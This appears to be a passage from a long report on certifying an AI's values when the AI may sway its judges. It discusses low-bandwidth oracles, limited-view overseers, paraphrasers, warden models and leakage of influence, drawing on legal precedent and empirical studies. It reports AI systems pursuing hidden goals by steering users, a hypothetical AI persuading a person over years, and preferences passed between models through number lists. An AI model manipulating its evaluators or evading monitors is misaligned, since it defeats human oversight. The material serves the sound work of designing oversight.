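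A certifier can't use Fantl's argument to dismiss the AI's whole case, because nobody yet knows whether its values are good. The argument applies better to narrower points. Judges may know that it is wrong to hide a serious diagnosis from patients in order to keep satisfaction scores high. If an AI produces an ingenious defence of the practice, they can treat the defence as evidence against the AI without having to refute it. They could list such fixed points before they hear anything, but they may list too many, as plenty of people in 1913 would have done by including the claim that women should not vote.

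Mill and Fantl disagree less about certification than it might seem. Mill's reasons for listening are strongest when judges are unsure or poorly informed, as with the screening programme. Fantl's reasons for refusing to listen are strongest when judges already know the answer and the arguer is much more skilful than they are. Much of certification will consist of the difficult cases, where the judges are unsure and the arguer is far more skilful.

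### Evidence that courts keep from juries

Courts have long accepted that people sometimes judge better with less information. In the United States, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to make jurors decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one, and not just because it hurts one side. The rule also lists other dangers, such as misleading the jury or wasting time.

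Evidence that a judge excludes under Rule 403 could have helped the jury reach the truth, since irrelevant evidence is inadmissible anyway. The rule allows exclusion only when the risks "substantially" outweigh the evidence's value, so admission is the default. Certifiers might reasonably exclude arguments by the AI under assessment by default, since the AI can choose its arguments for their effect on the judges. Either way, they should keep a record of what they withheld and why, as a court does, so that someone else can review the decision.

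A trial judge has to examine evidence to rule on it. This is usually safe, because judges are expected to set aside what might sway a jury. It is less safe when the evidence is an AI's argument, because an official who reads the argument to decide which parts the panel may see could be persuaded by it and let through too much.

*Old Chief v. United States* (1997) shows how a court can reduce the loss. Johnny Lynn Old Chief was on trial for several offences, including possessing a gun after a conviction for a serious crime. The prosecution had to prove the earlier conviction, which was for an assault that caused serious injury. Old Chief offered to admit that he had a conviction of the relevant kind, so that the jurors would not learn what it was for and conclude that he was violent. The trial court let the prosecution give the details anyway. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four,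 that this was a mistake because the admission proved the same point with much less risk of prejudice.

The justices also stressed that prosecutors may normally choose the evidence they use to prove their case, since a bare list of admitted facts can leave jurors without a sense of what happened. Old Chief's earlier conviction was different because it concerned only his legal status, not the story of the alleged crime. The county could make a similar distinction in the AI's case for closing the clinics. Ben needed to know that a similar district had cut hospital admissions, and staff could have added that district's figures to his file without showing him the AI's argument about them.

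## Letting part of the argument through

County staff would have to read the AI's argument before they could pick out the other district's figures for Ben. Other designs also aim to give judges some of the AI's information while limiting how much it can persuade them.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the low-bandwidth oracle alongside their counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. People always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, but the oracle must choose it from a list they have checked in advance. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no". A message of *k* bits can take 2ᵏ forms, so 5 bits are enough for 32 answers and 10 bits for 1,024. For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permitting only shorter ones.

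An AI can convey a lot by choosing from a short list. Suppose doctors write down 32 common reasons for ending a screening programme and ask the county's AI which one best applies to the programme it proposes closing. The AI picks overdiagnosis. Judges who would never have thought of this can now read about overdiagnosis in a textbook and look up the trials, without being exposed to the AI's advocacy. The drawback is that the AI can't give a reason that isn't on the list.

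The oracle's reward depends on its answer and on what happens next. Suppose it has to pick the stock that will do best over the coming week from a list of *n* companies, and its pick ranks *r*th. A suitable reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), which runs from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst. Some questions have no such result to check. A funder who asks which research project is most promising could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. That assessment can be entirely subjective, so whoever makes it shouldn't know which project the oracle chose.

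The oracle's reward for each question has to be final when that question ends, so that later events can't affect it. Otherwise the oracle would have a reason to choose its answers for their combined effect, and a hundred yes-or-no answers can together carry a 100-bit message that nobody has checked.

Answers that are safe one at a time may not be safe together. A pharmacist may know that each of 32 medicines is safe by itself, but two 5-bit answers can name any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and some pairs are dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles unless somebody can verify the first half before asking for the second. Suppose a missing file is in one of 1,024 drawers, which are in 32 cabinets of 32. If staff can confirm the cabinet from a catalogue, they can score the first oracle, shut it down and then ask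 another one for the drawer. If they can check only the complete answer, both oracles' rewards depend on what people do after reading the two halves together, so the oracles have in effect sent a single 10-bit message.

Like the published profit forecasts, an answer that people read can make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the oracle's speaking doesn't change which answer is best. In symbols,

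arg max E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = arg max E(*R*(*o*′)),

where *R*(*o*′) is the reward for answer *o*′, arg max picks the answer on the list with the highest expected reward, and *o* = ∅ means that the oracle gives no answer. Suppose stock A would rise by 5% and stock B by 4% if the oracle stayed silent. If naming a stock adds half a point to its rise, B could reach only 4.5%, and A is still the right answer. If naming a stock adds three points, B would rise by 7% and beat A, so the oracle could name either one and be right. It would then be deciding the outcome instead of predicting it.

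A certifier can meet this condition by asking the AI to predict an insulated panel's score and keeping the prediction from the panel.

A fixed list keeps the AI from arguing, but judges may still accept what it says. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, moral advice without reasons moved people as much as advice with plausible reasons. Shortening the AI's messages protects people only partly. An AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down and limited to short messages still moved opinion by about 10 points.

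### Overseers who see only small pieces

In 2018 the AI safety researcher William Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer while explaining iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for supervising an AI on questions too hard for one person. An overseer splits such a question into easier ones, gives them to AI assistants or copies of itself, and combines the answers.

A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who reads whatever they can in the time allowed, between 15 minutes and a day. They bring common sense, but they might read a misleading argument or a threat that turns them against the system's purpose. The problem could then spread to other overseers. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along unread.

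Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already give 10⁸ combinations, so each input would be tiny, but people could test them all. At a minute each, this would take a thousand people working full time about ten months. As Saunders pointed out, the answers would then form a table that could replace the overseer. A set of 10⁸ inputs corresponds to about 27 bits, far more than the 5 bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Nobody has measured how large a set must be to become unsafe.

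The county could split its clinic decision between overseers. One sees that a journey would lengthen from 15 minutes to 50 and marks this as a heavy burden. Another sees that 400 of 2,000 patients would bear a heavy burden and marks this as too many. Together they reach Ben's verdict without seeing the AI's case. But whoever split the question had to know that individual journeys mattered as well as the average.

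Saunders thought overseers limited to small views would lose a lot. People rely on knowledge they can't put into words, as translators do when they read a whole sentence, and low-bandwidth overseers would have to manage without it. Somebody would also have to work out explicit rules for reasoning about difficult philosophical questions before these overseers could handle them. These complications made Saunders more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work.

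Later work mostly used larger pieces, and nobody seems to have built a working system around overseers who see only a couple of words. Ought, a research nonprofit, ran experiments in which each person worked briefly on part of a problem. Participants first answered questions and later evaluated answers, and Ought eventually turned to building a research assistant called Elicit. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by having people judge summaries of short sections, then summaries of those summaries. People who had read the books rated only about 5% of the model's book summaries as highly as a typical human summary.

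### Removing the style and keeping the facts

To give judges the AI's whole case in neutral form, a person or a second AI can paraphrase each message, keeping its meaning and removing its style. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that this should work best against persuasion that depends on presentation. It should do very little against deception or rational argument, which work mainly through content.

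Suppose the AI had told Ana that families would finally get back precious time they now waste on the road. A paraphraser would reduce this to the figure for average travel time. That would remove the sentiment, but Ana still wouldn't learn about the patients with much longer journeys.

No experiment seems to have directly measured how much of an AI's persuasive effect in conversation remains after a neutral rewrite, but a few come close. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had GPT-4o rewrite English and German arguments to make them more or less emotional without changing their content. Raters gave the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content. Other readers judged which of two arguments for the same position was more convincing, in their original and rewritten forms. Their judgment stayed the same in 54 to 62% of cases, depending on the set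 of arguments.

When emotion mattered, its effect depended on the subject. It helped more often than it hurt in parliamentary debates, but in a set of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Rewriting those German arguments without emotion would therefore often have made them more convincing. The readers judged only which argument was better, not whether it had changed their opinion.

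In 2014 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested rewriting on experts by giving 300 clinicians summaries of cancer trials that had found no clear benefit on their main measure. Some summaries contained "spin", reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, and others were neutral rewrites. Clinicians who read the spin rated the treatments about 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The rewrites changed emphasis as well as wording, so a pure paraphrase would probably have removed less of the effect.

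*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) used 30 of the same pairs to test language models. Spin swayed the models too, and they could keep it in simplified versions of the summaries. A machine paraphraser might also preserve the slant of the original text.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest that changing a strong AI persuader's style would do little to reduce its persuasiveness. Their AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce its lead. The number of claims explained much more of that lead, and a faithful paraphrase keeps every claim.

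A rewriter can also lose the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays were 69% more likely to take no side when people relied heavily on a language model to write them. Drafts that a model had edited also differed greatly in meaning from the final drafts people wrote themselves. Chen and Eger's rewrites preserved the original content better, perhaps because the instructions asked for that. Someone other than the judges should compare a sample of the paraphrases with the originals.

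### Notices and wardens

A certifier could instead show judges the whole conversation and tell them what the AI is trying to do. Warnings did little in the experiments described earlier, but a more specific one has worked better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 when a label identified it as an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. A certifier can't simply copy this, because nobody has a reliable written statement of the AI's aims, and having one would leave much less to certify.

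*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second language model, the warden, which followed a chat between a person and an AI and sent the person private advice when it detected manipulation. The warden couldn't block or change messages, and it couldn't see the AI's private reasoning, so it had to detect manipulation from the conversation itself. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to open to a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund that earned a higher fee.

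The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, although the warden was a weaker model than the AI it watched. The rate fell by 45 points for the investment decision, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. It fell by only 19 points for hiring, a difference that could be due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, and *a* is the share of AI advisers with hidden goals, a warden improves decisions when

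0.350*a* > 0.086(1 − *a*),

that is, when *a* is above about 20%. A certifier who thinks that approving a bad AI is ten times worse than rejecting a good one would want a warden whenever *a* is above about 2.4%.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the people. Wardens cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. The warden's ability made only a modest difference. The manipulator succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the model it protected, and 10.8% of the time against one as capable as the manipulator. Letting wardens explain their concerns made a larger difference. In a separate comparison, the manipulator's success rate was 23 percentage points lower with these wardens than with wardens that could send only a fixed alert. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice against manipulators much more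 closely than real people did, so these figures are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well they would protect people.

Another experiment with people found a large benefit from advice during the chat. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI moved participants' beliefs 15.3 points toward its objective when they had no help, and 3.3 points when the interface pointed out the AI's manipulative tactics as they talked.

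Selective honesty is probably harder for a warden to catch than pressure. Wachowiak and colleagues told their warden to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt and suspicious claims, so it might not have warned Ana about an average that was true but misleading.

### When the intermediary is a machine

A machine warden or paraphraser has to read everything the AI writes, so it might need protection too. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much advocacy sways language models that act as judges. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Then 20 judges, some of them the same model with different settings, decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. The researchers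 assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would have favoured each advocate about half the time.

Stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to more than 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials.

The judge that seemed hardest to sway was a small model, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. But its verdicts changed most often when the order of presentation changed, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. When given only an argument against the verdict it had reached unaided, it switched 82% of the time. Larger models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic switched 7 to 19% of the time in the same test. A certifier who measured only how often the better advocate won could therefore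 mistake such a judge for an independent one.

Being moved by a better argument isn't a fault in itself. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle noted that there would be no point in letting parties argue before a judge who couldn't be persuaded. He worried that a very persuadable judge favours whoever can afford the best advocate. In certification, the best advocate may be the AI under assessment.

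Suttle and Lillis couldn't determine how much of the effect came from legal substance and how much from presentation. Substance seems to have played some part. In all eight comparisons, advocates that had seen the arguments from the real case beat copies of themselves that hadn't, though mostly by small margins. The study had no human judges for comparison, so the model judges may be no easier to sway than people.

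A warden that the AI sometimes sways can still help someone who has no other help, as the weak wardens did. But a certifier should test a machine intermediary before relying on it. One check is to give it the same material in different orders and treat the case as undecided if the verdict changes.

### What each design keeps and whom it trusts

| Design | Information the judge gets | Influence it blocks | Who must be trustworthy |
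|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | One answer from a list | The AI's arguments and wording | Whoever writes the list and scores the answers |
| Limited-view overseers | A small piece each | Long arguments | Whoever divides up the question |
| Neutral paraphrase | All the AI's claims | Style and emotional appeals | The rewriter |
| Notice of the AI's aims | The whole conversation and the stated aims | None directly, but people resist more | Whoever reports the aims |
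| Warden | The whole conversation and advice | None directly, but people resist more | The warden |

People can write a list of answers before the AI has made any argument, so nobody has to read its case to protect the judges from it. Paraphrasers and wardens preserve far more information, but they have to examine the AI's case themselves, like a trial judge ruling on evidence.

The county could use a list first and a warden later. The AI would pick its reasons from the doctors' list, staff would collect the evidence on those reasons, and the judges would record a verdict. The judges would talk to the AI only after that, with a warden present. If their approval rose, a reviewer could check whether the warden had objected to the claims that changed their minds.

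## How influence reaches unexposed people

Leakage is AI influence that reaches supposedly unexposed people indirectly. For example, judges might record their verdicts before talking to the AI but have already spent months listening to neighbours who use it. Leakage can affect an insulated judge, but it does the most damage to an unexposed panel, which is useful only as long as the AI hasn't influenced its members.

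Comparing an exposed group with a panel depends on what statisticians call the non-interference assumption. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide for people who run field experiments, states it as

*yᵢ*(*zᵢ*, *Z*) = *yᵢ*(*zᵢ*′, *Z*′) whenever *zᵢ* = *zᵢ*′,

where *yᵢ* is person *i*'s outcome, *zᵢ* records whether that person got the treatment, and *Z* records who got it across the whole experiment. In the county's case, Ben's opinion of the AI may depend on whether Ben has talked to it, but not on whether Ana has. The assumption is usually safe for a headache pill. It is much less safe for an argument, because people repeat arguments.

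### What leakage does to the gap

Suppose 40% of people would approve of an AI if nobody had been exposed to it, and exposure raises approval by 30 percentage points. Let λ be the fraction of that increase that reaches the unexposed panel. Approval is then 70% in the exposed group and (40 + 30λ)% in the panel, so the gap is 30(1 − λ) points.

| λ | Exposed group | Panel | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
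| 0 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The AI has changed the most minds in the last row, yet that row looks the most reassuring. A large majority approves, and people who had no contact with the AI agree with people who did. The figures would be the same if the AI had influenced nobody and its merits had been obvious to 70% of people from the start.

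Leakage was probably slight in the county's two-hour experiment, because both groups answered before they had much chance to talk to each other. If the exposed residents instead keep the AI for six months and the county finds the same 72% and 48%, the true effect is 24/(1 − λ) points. If λ is 0.2, the AI raised approval by 30 points, from 42% to 72%. If λ is 0.5, it raised approval by 48 points, from 24% to 72%. In the second case, the AI persuaded 63% of the people who would otherwise have refused, and an exposed person's approval multiplies the odds that the AI is good by about 1.3. The county would calculate 1.5 if it ignored leakage.

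λ will tend to rise as more people use the AI. Take someone who talks regularly with ten people, and treat those ten as a random draw from the population. If 5% of the population uses the AI, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does. At 20% the chance is 11%, and at 50% it is one in a thousand.

λ can also be negative. If the exposed residents become tiresome about their new assistant, the panel may turn against it, and the gap will then overstate the AI's influence. EGAP warns that the direction of this kind of bias is generally hard to guess.

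### Conversation with people the AI has persuaded

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed a "two-step flow" of influence after studying the 1940 presidential election in an Ohio county. A minority of attentive people pick up ideas from radio and newspapers, then pass them on in conversation. *No Need to Watch* (Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, 2017) tested this idea with American partisan media. People who had not watched a programme changed their opinions after discussing its subject with people who had, though the effect depended on who was in the discussion group. Partisan channels have fairly small audiences, so a study that counts only their viewers may miss much of their influence.

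The political scientist David Nickerson estimated this kind of spread in 2008. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and encouraged whoever opened the door to vote. At other households, chosen at random, they talked about recycling instead. The effect on the other voter was about 60% as large as the effect on the person at the door, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6. But turnout may be easier to pass on than an opinion, since one spouse can take the other along to the polling station. Influence also seems to weaken quickly outside the home. EGAP cites a later turnout experiment that found no spread between neighbours who shared a nine-digit ZIP code.

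The best evidence that influence does not spread widely to unexposed people comes from Wilke, Green and Cooper (2019), in *A Placebo Design to Detect Spillovers from an Education-Entertainment Experiment in Uganda*. They held free film festivals in 56 Ugandan villages in 2015 and 112 in 2016. During the intermissions, they showed short dramas about violence against women, teachers who miss school, or the stigma of abortion. They chose at random which villages saw which dramas, and some villages saw none. About two months later, interviewers surveyed people who had attended and people who had not.

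The dramas clearly changed some of their viewers' attitudes, but Wilke and colleagues found little sign that the change had spread to other people. They had a good chance of detecting any spread. Of the 7,965 people surveyed, 19% had attended and another 41% were friends or relatives of someone who had. Because these friends and relatives outnumbered viewers by more than two to one, the total effect of the dramas would have doubled if each had been affected about 0.45 times as much as a viewer (λ ≈ 0.45). The villages were also close-knit, and few residents had much other entertainment to talk about.

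Viewers may have talked afterwards about the main films, which were popular American ones, rather than the drama. The drama also lasted only a few minutes, so it gave them few arguments to repeat. An AI supplies dozens of arguments, and it can write the message that a user sends to a sceptical brother. But most people would remember only a few of its arguments, so a persuaded friend is likely to be much less persuasive than the AI, although there may be many such friends. One published list of safeguards against highly persuasive AI simply assumes that persuasion does not pass from person to person.

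### Words that people pick up from AI

Researchers know more about how AI changes vocabulary, because words are easy to count. Early versions of ChatGPT overused "delve", "meticulous", "boast" and other words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in podcasts. The latest version of their study covers 737,083 hours of conversation up to April 2026. They kept only episodes that sounded unscripted, since a host with a script might be reading ChatGPT's words.

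ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so the researchers had no group of unexposed speakers to study and compared words instead. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than its synthetic control predicted. Education podcasts used it 32% more than predicted and business podcasts 31% more, while sports podcasts used it slightly less. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight less common.

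Use of "delve" later fell, and by the last months of the study it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models no longer overused it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their predicted levels. This fits the idea that people resist an influence once they notice it, though the change in the models makes it hard to be sure.

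An experiment with 496 people showed how they might pick up a chatbot's words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything about its vocabulary. The chatbot gave no reasons for preferring its word, so warning people to be on guard against arguments would not have helped.

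Two smaller studies also found that words associated with AI had become more common in speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from 17 science, technology and conversation podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, with an average rise of about 23% after weighting. Synonyms of those words rose by about 3%. The researchers did not settle on a cause, because many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because podcasters were discussing AI alignment. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more AI-style words in both the papers and the talks at machine-learning conferences.

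All three studies measured wording, and saying "delve" doesn't mean someone has adopted ChatGPT's opinions. Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" the same way, but they did not test this. Values are probably harder to pass on than wording, because people seldom care whether they say "mug" or "cup", whereas a new moral view may conflict with their existing beliefs. The studies do establish that an AI's preference can appear in unscripted human speech without anyone arguing for it.

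Yakura and colleagues chose comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, but they concede that its influence might have leaked into those words too. In a simulated social network, they found that one highly connected source could change the language of people who had no direct contact with it.

### Text that everyone reads, including machines

A panel member who has never opened a chatbot still reads text that chatbots helped to write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to PubMed, the main index of medical research, in 2024, and that models may have substantially altered 6.5 to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found that AI-detection software flagged about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024. Russell,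 Karpinska and colleagues estimated in 2025 that about 9% of new articles in American newspapers were partly or wholly AI-written. These figures are one to two years old, and the current ones may well be higher.

The concentration of sources matters as well as the amount of text. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that people normally pick up language from many separate speakers and authors, whereas a language model gathers a whole population's writing, transforms it and sends the result back to that population. The different slants of a thousand journalists partly cancel out, but if they all draft with the same model, a slant in the model can appear in all their articles.

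Nobody seems to have measured whether reading text written with AI help changes people's values. The nearest evidence is a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and both their essays and their answers to a later survey leaned toward that side. These participants used the assistant directly, so the effect on people who only read their essays would presumably be weaker.

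Machine evaluators are more exposed than human panels because they learn from enormous amounts of recent text. Anderson and colleagues point out that what people write today will train future models. Yakura and colleagues note that some researchers had counted on human language as an independent anchor to stop models from drifting, and argue that it is no longer independent.

AI models can pass on preferences as well as words. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. Although the lists never mentioned an animal, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only when both models had started from the same model or very similar ones. A developer who wants an independent machine judge should therefore not build it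 from the same base as the AI it will assess, or train it on that AI's output, even if someone has checked the output and found it harmless.

### Jurors who have read the newspapers

Courts have long dealt with leakage through news coverage of crimes. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt* combined 98 experimental results and found that coverage hostile to a defendant made people more likely to think them guilty, while favourable coverage had the opposite effect. The size of the effect varied with the type of crime and whether researchers looked at individual jurors or whole juries. However, the communication scholar Jon Bruschke argues in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* that the effect is massively overstated.

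Bias from pretrial publicity can last through a real trial, where jurors hear days of evidence after reading the news. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) found this in people who followed the evidence from a real case. The bias was similar in people who had seen the coverage in ordinary life and people who had seen it in the experiment.

Publicity seems to work partly by changing how jurors interpret the evidence. *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) analysed 30 mock-jury deliberations and found that jurors who had read hostile coverage were more likely to discuss ambiguous facts in a way that supported the prosecution. Similarly, a panel member under the AI's indirect influence may read a doubtful entry in its logs as an honest mistake, without ever quoting the AI.

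Courts often assume that deliberation will correct this kind of bias. Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy examined that assumption in *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me* (2020), with 495 mock jurors on 96 juries, some of which mixed jurors who had read different coverage. In USF Sarasota-Manatee's *Bias by design*, Ruva says her comparisons of verdicts before and after deliberation have shown that jurors who had read only irrelevant news took on the bias of those who had read hostile coverage, instead of correcting it. A certifier should therefore collect panel members' verdicts before they discuss the case, since a few exposed members could influence the rest.

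The easiest remedy is to ask jurors to set aside what they have read. Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019), a summary of the same study, concludes that such requests do little. In *Trial by tabloid* (2022), mock jurors read coverage of a murder and watched the trial about nine days later. Showing them an educational video about bias just before the trial did not reduce the effect of the coverage.

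A court can also move the trial to a place where fewer people have heard of the case. In the 1950s, Leslie Irvin was accused of a murder near Evansville, Indiana, and the court moved his trial to the next county, where the same newspapers went to about 95% of homes. Of 430 potential jurors, the court excused 268 because they had already firmly decided that Irvin was guilty, and eight of the 12 it seated also thought he was guilty. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). The move failed because people in both counties had seen the same coverage, and an AI available on every phone would leave no obvious place to move a trial. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarises a study of death-penalty cases by Shirin Bakhshay and Craig Haney, which found that courts rarely moved the trial even though the coverage was highly negative.

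The strictest remedy is sequestration, in which the court keeps jurors in a hotel and controls their news and visitors. It usually begins after jury selection, so it can't remove what jurors already know. Hardly anyone seems to have tested experimentally whether it improves verdicts, but it clearly burdens jurors. In O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial, jurors spent almost nine months in isolation, and the judge dismissed ten of the original 24 jurors and alternates for various reasons. A certifier measuring slow changes in values would have to isolate a panel for much longer than that.

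### When other people's arguments may come from an AI

Jurors at least know that their fellow jurors are speaking for themselves. In a 2021 forum discussion, Christiano and the computer scientist Wei Dai debated whether people can still reason together once anyone might have an AI choosing their words.

Dai imagined telling an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, over years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some moral theory and began spreading it to his friends. Each message would look like ordinary conversation about philosophy. Dai asked how anyone could avoid such attacks except by retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AI systems.

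Christiano expected automated systems to read most messages before people did and tell them what effect the sender intended. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If the attacker's AI can predict that a message will lead the recipient into a mistake, an equally capable AI working for the recipient can predict it too.

Suppose an honest person's remarks are as likely to push a listener away from some theory as toward it. An attacker's AI drafts three such remarks each time and sends the one that most favours the theory. All three drafts point away from the theory only one time in eight, so seven out of eight remarks sent point toward it. An honest person might have made any one of these remarks, but over 20 remarks the attacker would average 17.5 in favour of the theory, and an honest speaker would reach 17 or more only about once in 800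 conversations. A defender that tracked the whole conversation would therefore have reason to suspect the attacker.

But an honest person who has found a good argument for the theory will also keep pushing in one direction. Christiano conceded that his AI would see only the message that arrived, not the drafts the attacker rejected, so it might not be able to tell manipulation from good reasoning. He thought this would matter when the right answer depends on something that other people know but he and his AI don't. Moral argument often seems to be like that, since people learn things from others' experience that they could not have worked out alone.

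Dai saw a serious flaw in a filter that flags anything an uninfluenced person would be unlikely to say. Anyone who changed their mind for good reasons would look suspicious, and their own AI might advise them to keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would say. If the first filters were poor, people might never improve them together, because any suggested improvement could be another attack.

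Christiano responded to the worry about bubbles by proposing to postpone the hardest moral questions. During a short period of very rapid technological change, people could tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, then return to those questions afterwards. He doubted that people would stop arguing in the meantime, and this worried him more than whether communities could later learn to trust one another again. Christiano therefore partly wanted the pause in moral thought that Dai feared, provided it was temporary.

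Christiano and Dai disagreed about similar risks in the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, in which Christiano hopes that AI systems will earn money for people and protect them while they work out what they want. Dai replied that good habits of reasoning may have spread partly because societies that had them outcompeted the others. Without that pressure, a group's standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothes do. Christiano saw little evidence that permanent decline of this kind would be widespread. Dai thought bad deliberation would probably reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a 10% loss from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% from harder ones.

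These percentages are guesses, but the argument about filters applies directly to certification. Christiano's defence assumes that the defender is as capable as the attacker. When the possible attacker is the AI under assessment, the certifier may have nothing as capable. Equal ability may not be essential, since the weaker wardens described earlier still gave people a good deal of protection, but those wardens were looking for cruder manipulation than Dai had in mind. Christiano was also particularly worried about people locking in a mistaken view, and favoured limits on some kinds of binding commitment. A certificate that expires after a year would be a modest limit of this kind.

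### Whole communities, later releases and old records

Wilke and colleagues' experiment shows how a certifier could measure leakage. They assigned whole villages to groups, at least four kilometres apart, so that most of a viewer's friends and relatives would be in the same group as the viewer. The county could similarly offer its AI in 20 of 40 villages, chosen at random. If approval is 40% in the villages without the AI, 55% among non-users in the villages with it, and 70% among users, λ appears to be (55 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 0.5.

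That calculation is too simple, because non-users may already have been more sceptical. Wilke and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same main films in every village, so the dramas shown in the intermissions didn't affect who came. The county could offer the other 20 villages an assistant that fills in tax forms and never discusses its own values or the health budget. It could then compare the friends and relatives of users in both sets of villages.

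The main drawback is that the survey needs a larger sample. People in the same village tend to think alike, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 people from different villages. If 5% of the variation in approval lies between villages, and the county surveys 20 people in each, it needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people. Detecting a 10-point gap would then take about 780 people in each group instead of 400. Wilke and colleagues grouped similar villages together before the lottery, which made their loss of precision much smaller.

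Distance is also a weaker barrier in most places than it was in rural Uganda, where only 20% of the people surveyed had a phone with internet access. EGAP warns that separating communities does not block influence by radio, telephone or internet. Where everyone is online, a villager's closest friend may live in another town, so the experiment might have to assign whole regions or countries, and there are few of those to compare.

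A developer could also release an AI region by region, in random order. Each region would serve as a comparison group until it received the AI. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT this way, Yakura and colleagues would have had some unexposed speakers to study. But people in the later regions would read about the AI in advance, and some would find a way to use it. After an order from the data protection authority in 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the use of tools for getting round such blocks rose during that time. A six-month delay would also be too short to reveal changes in values that take ten years, and few companies would accept a longer delay.

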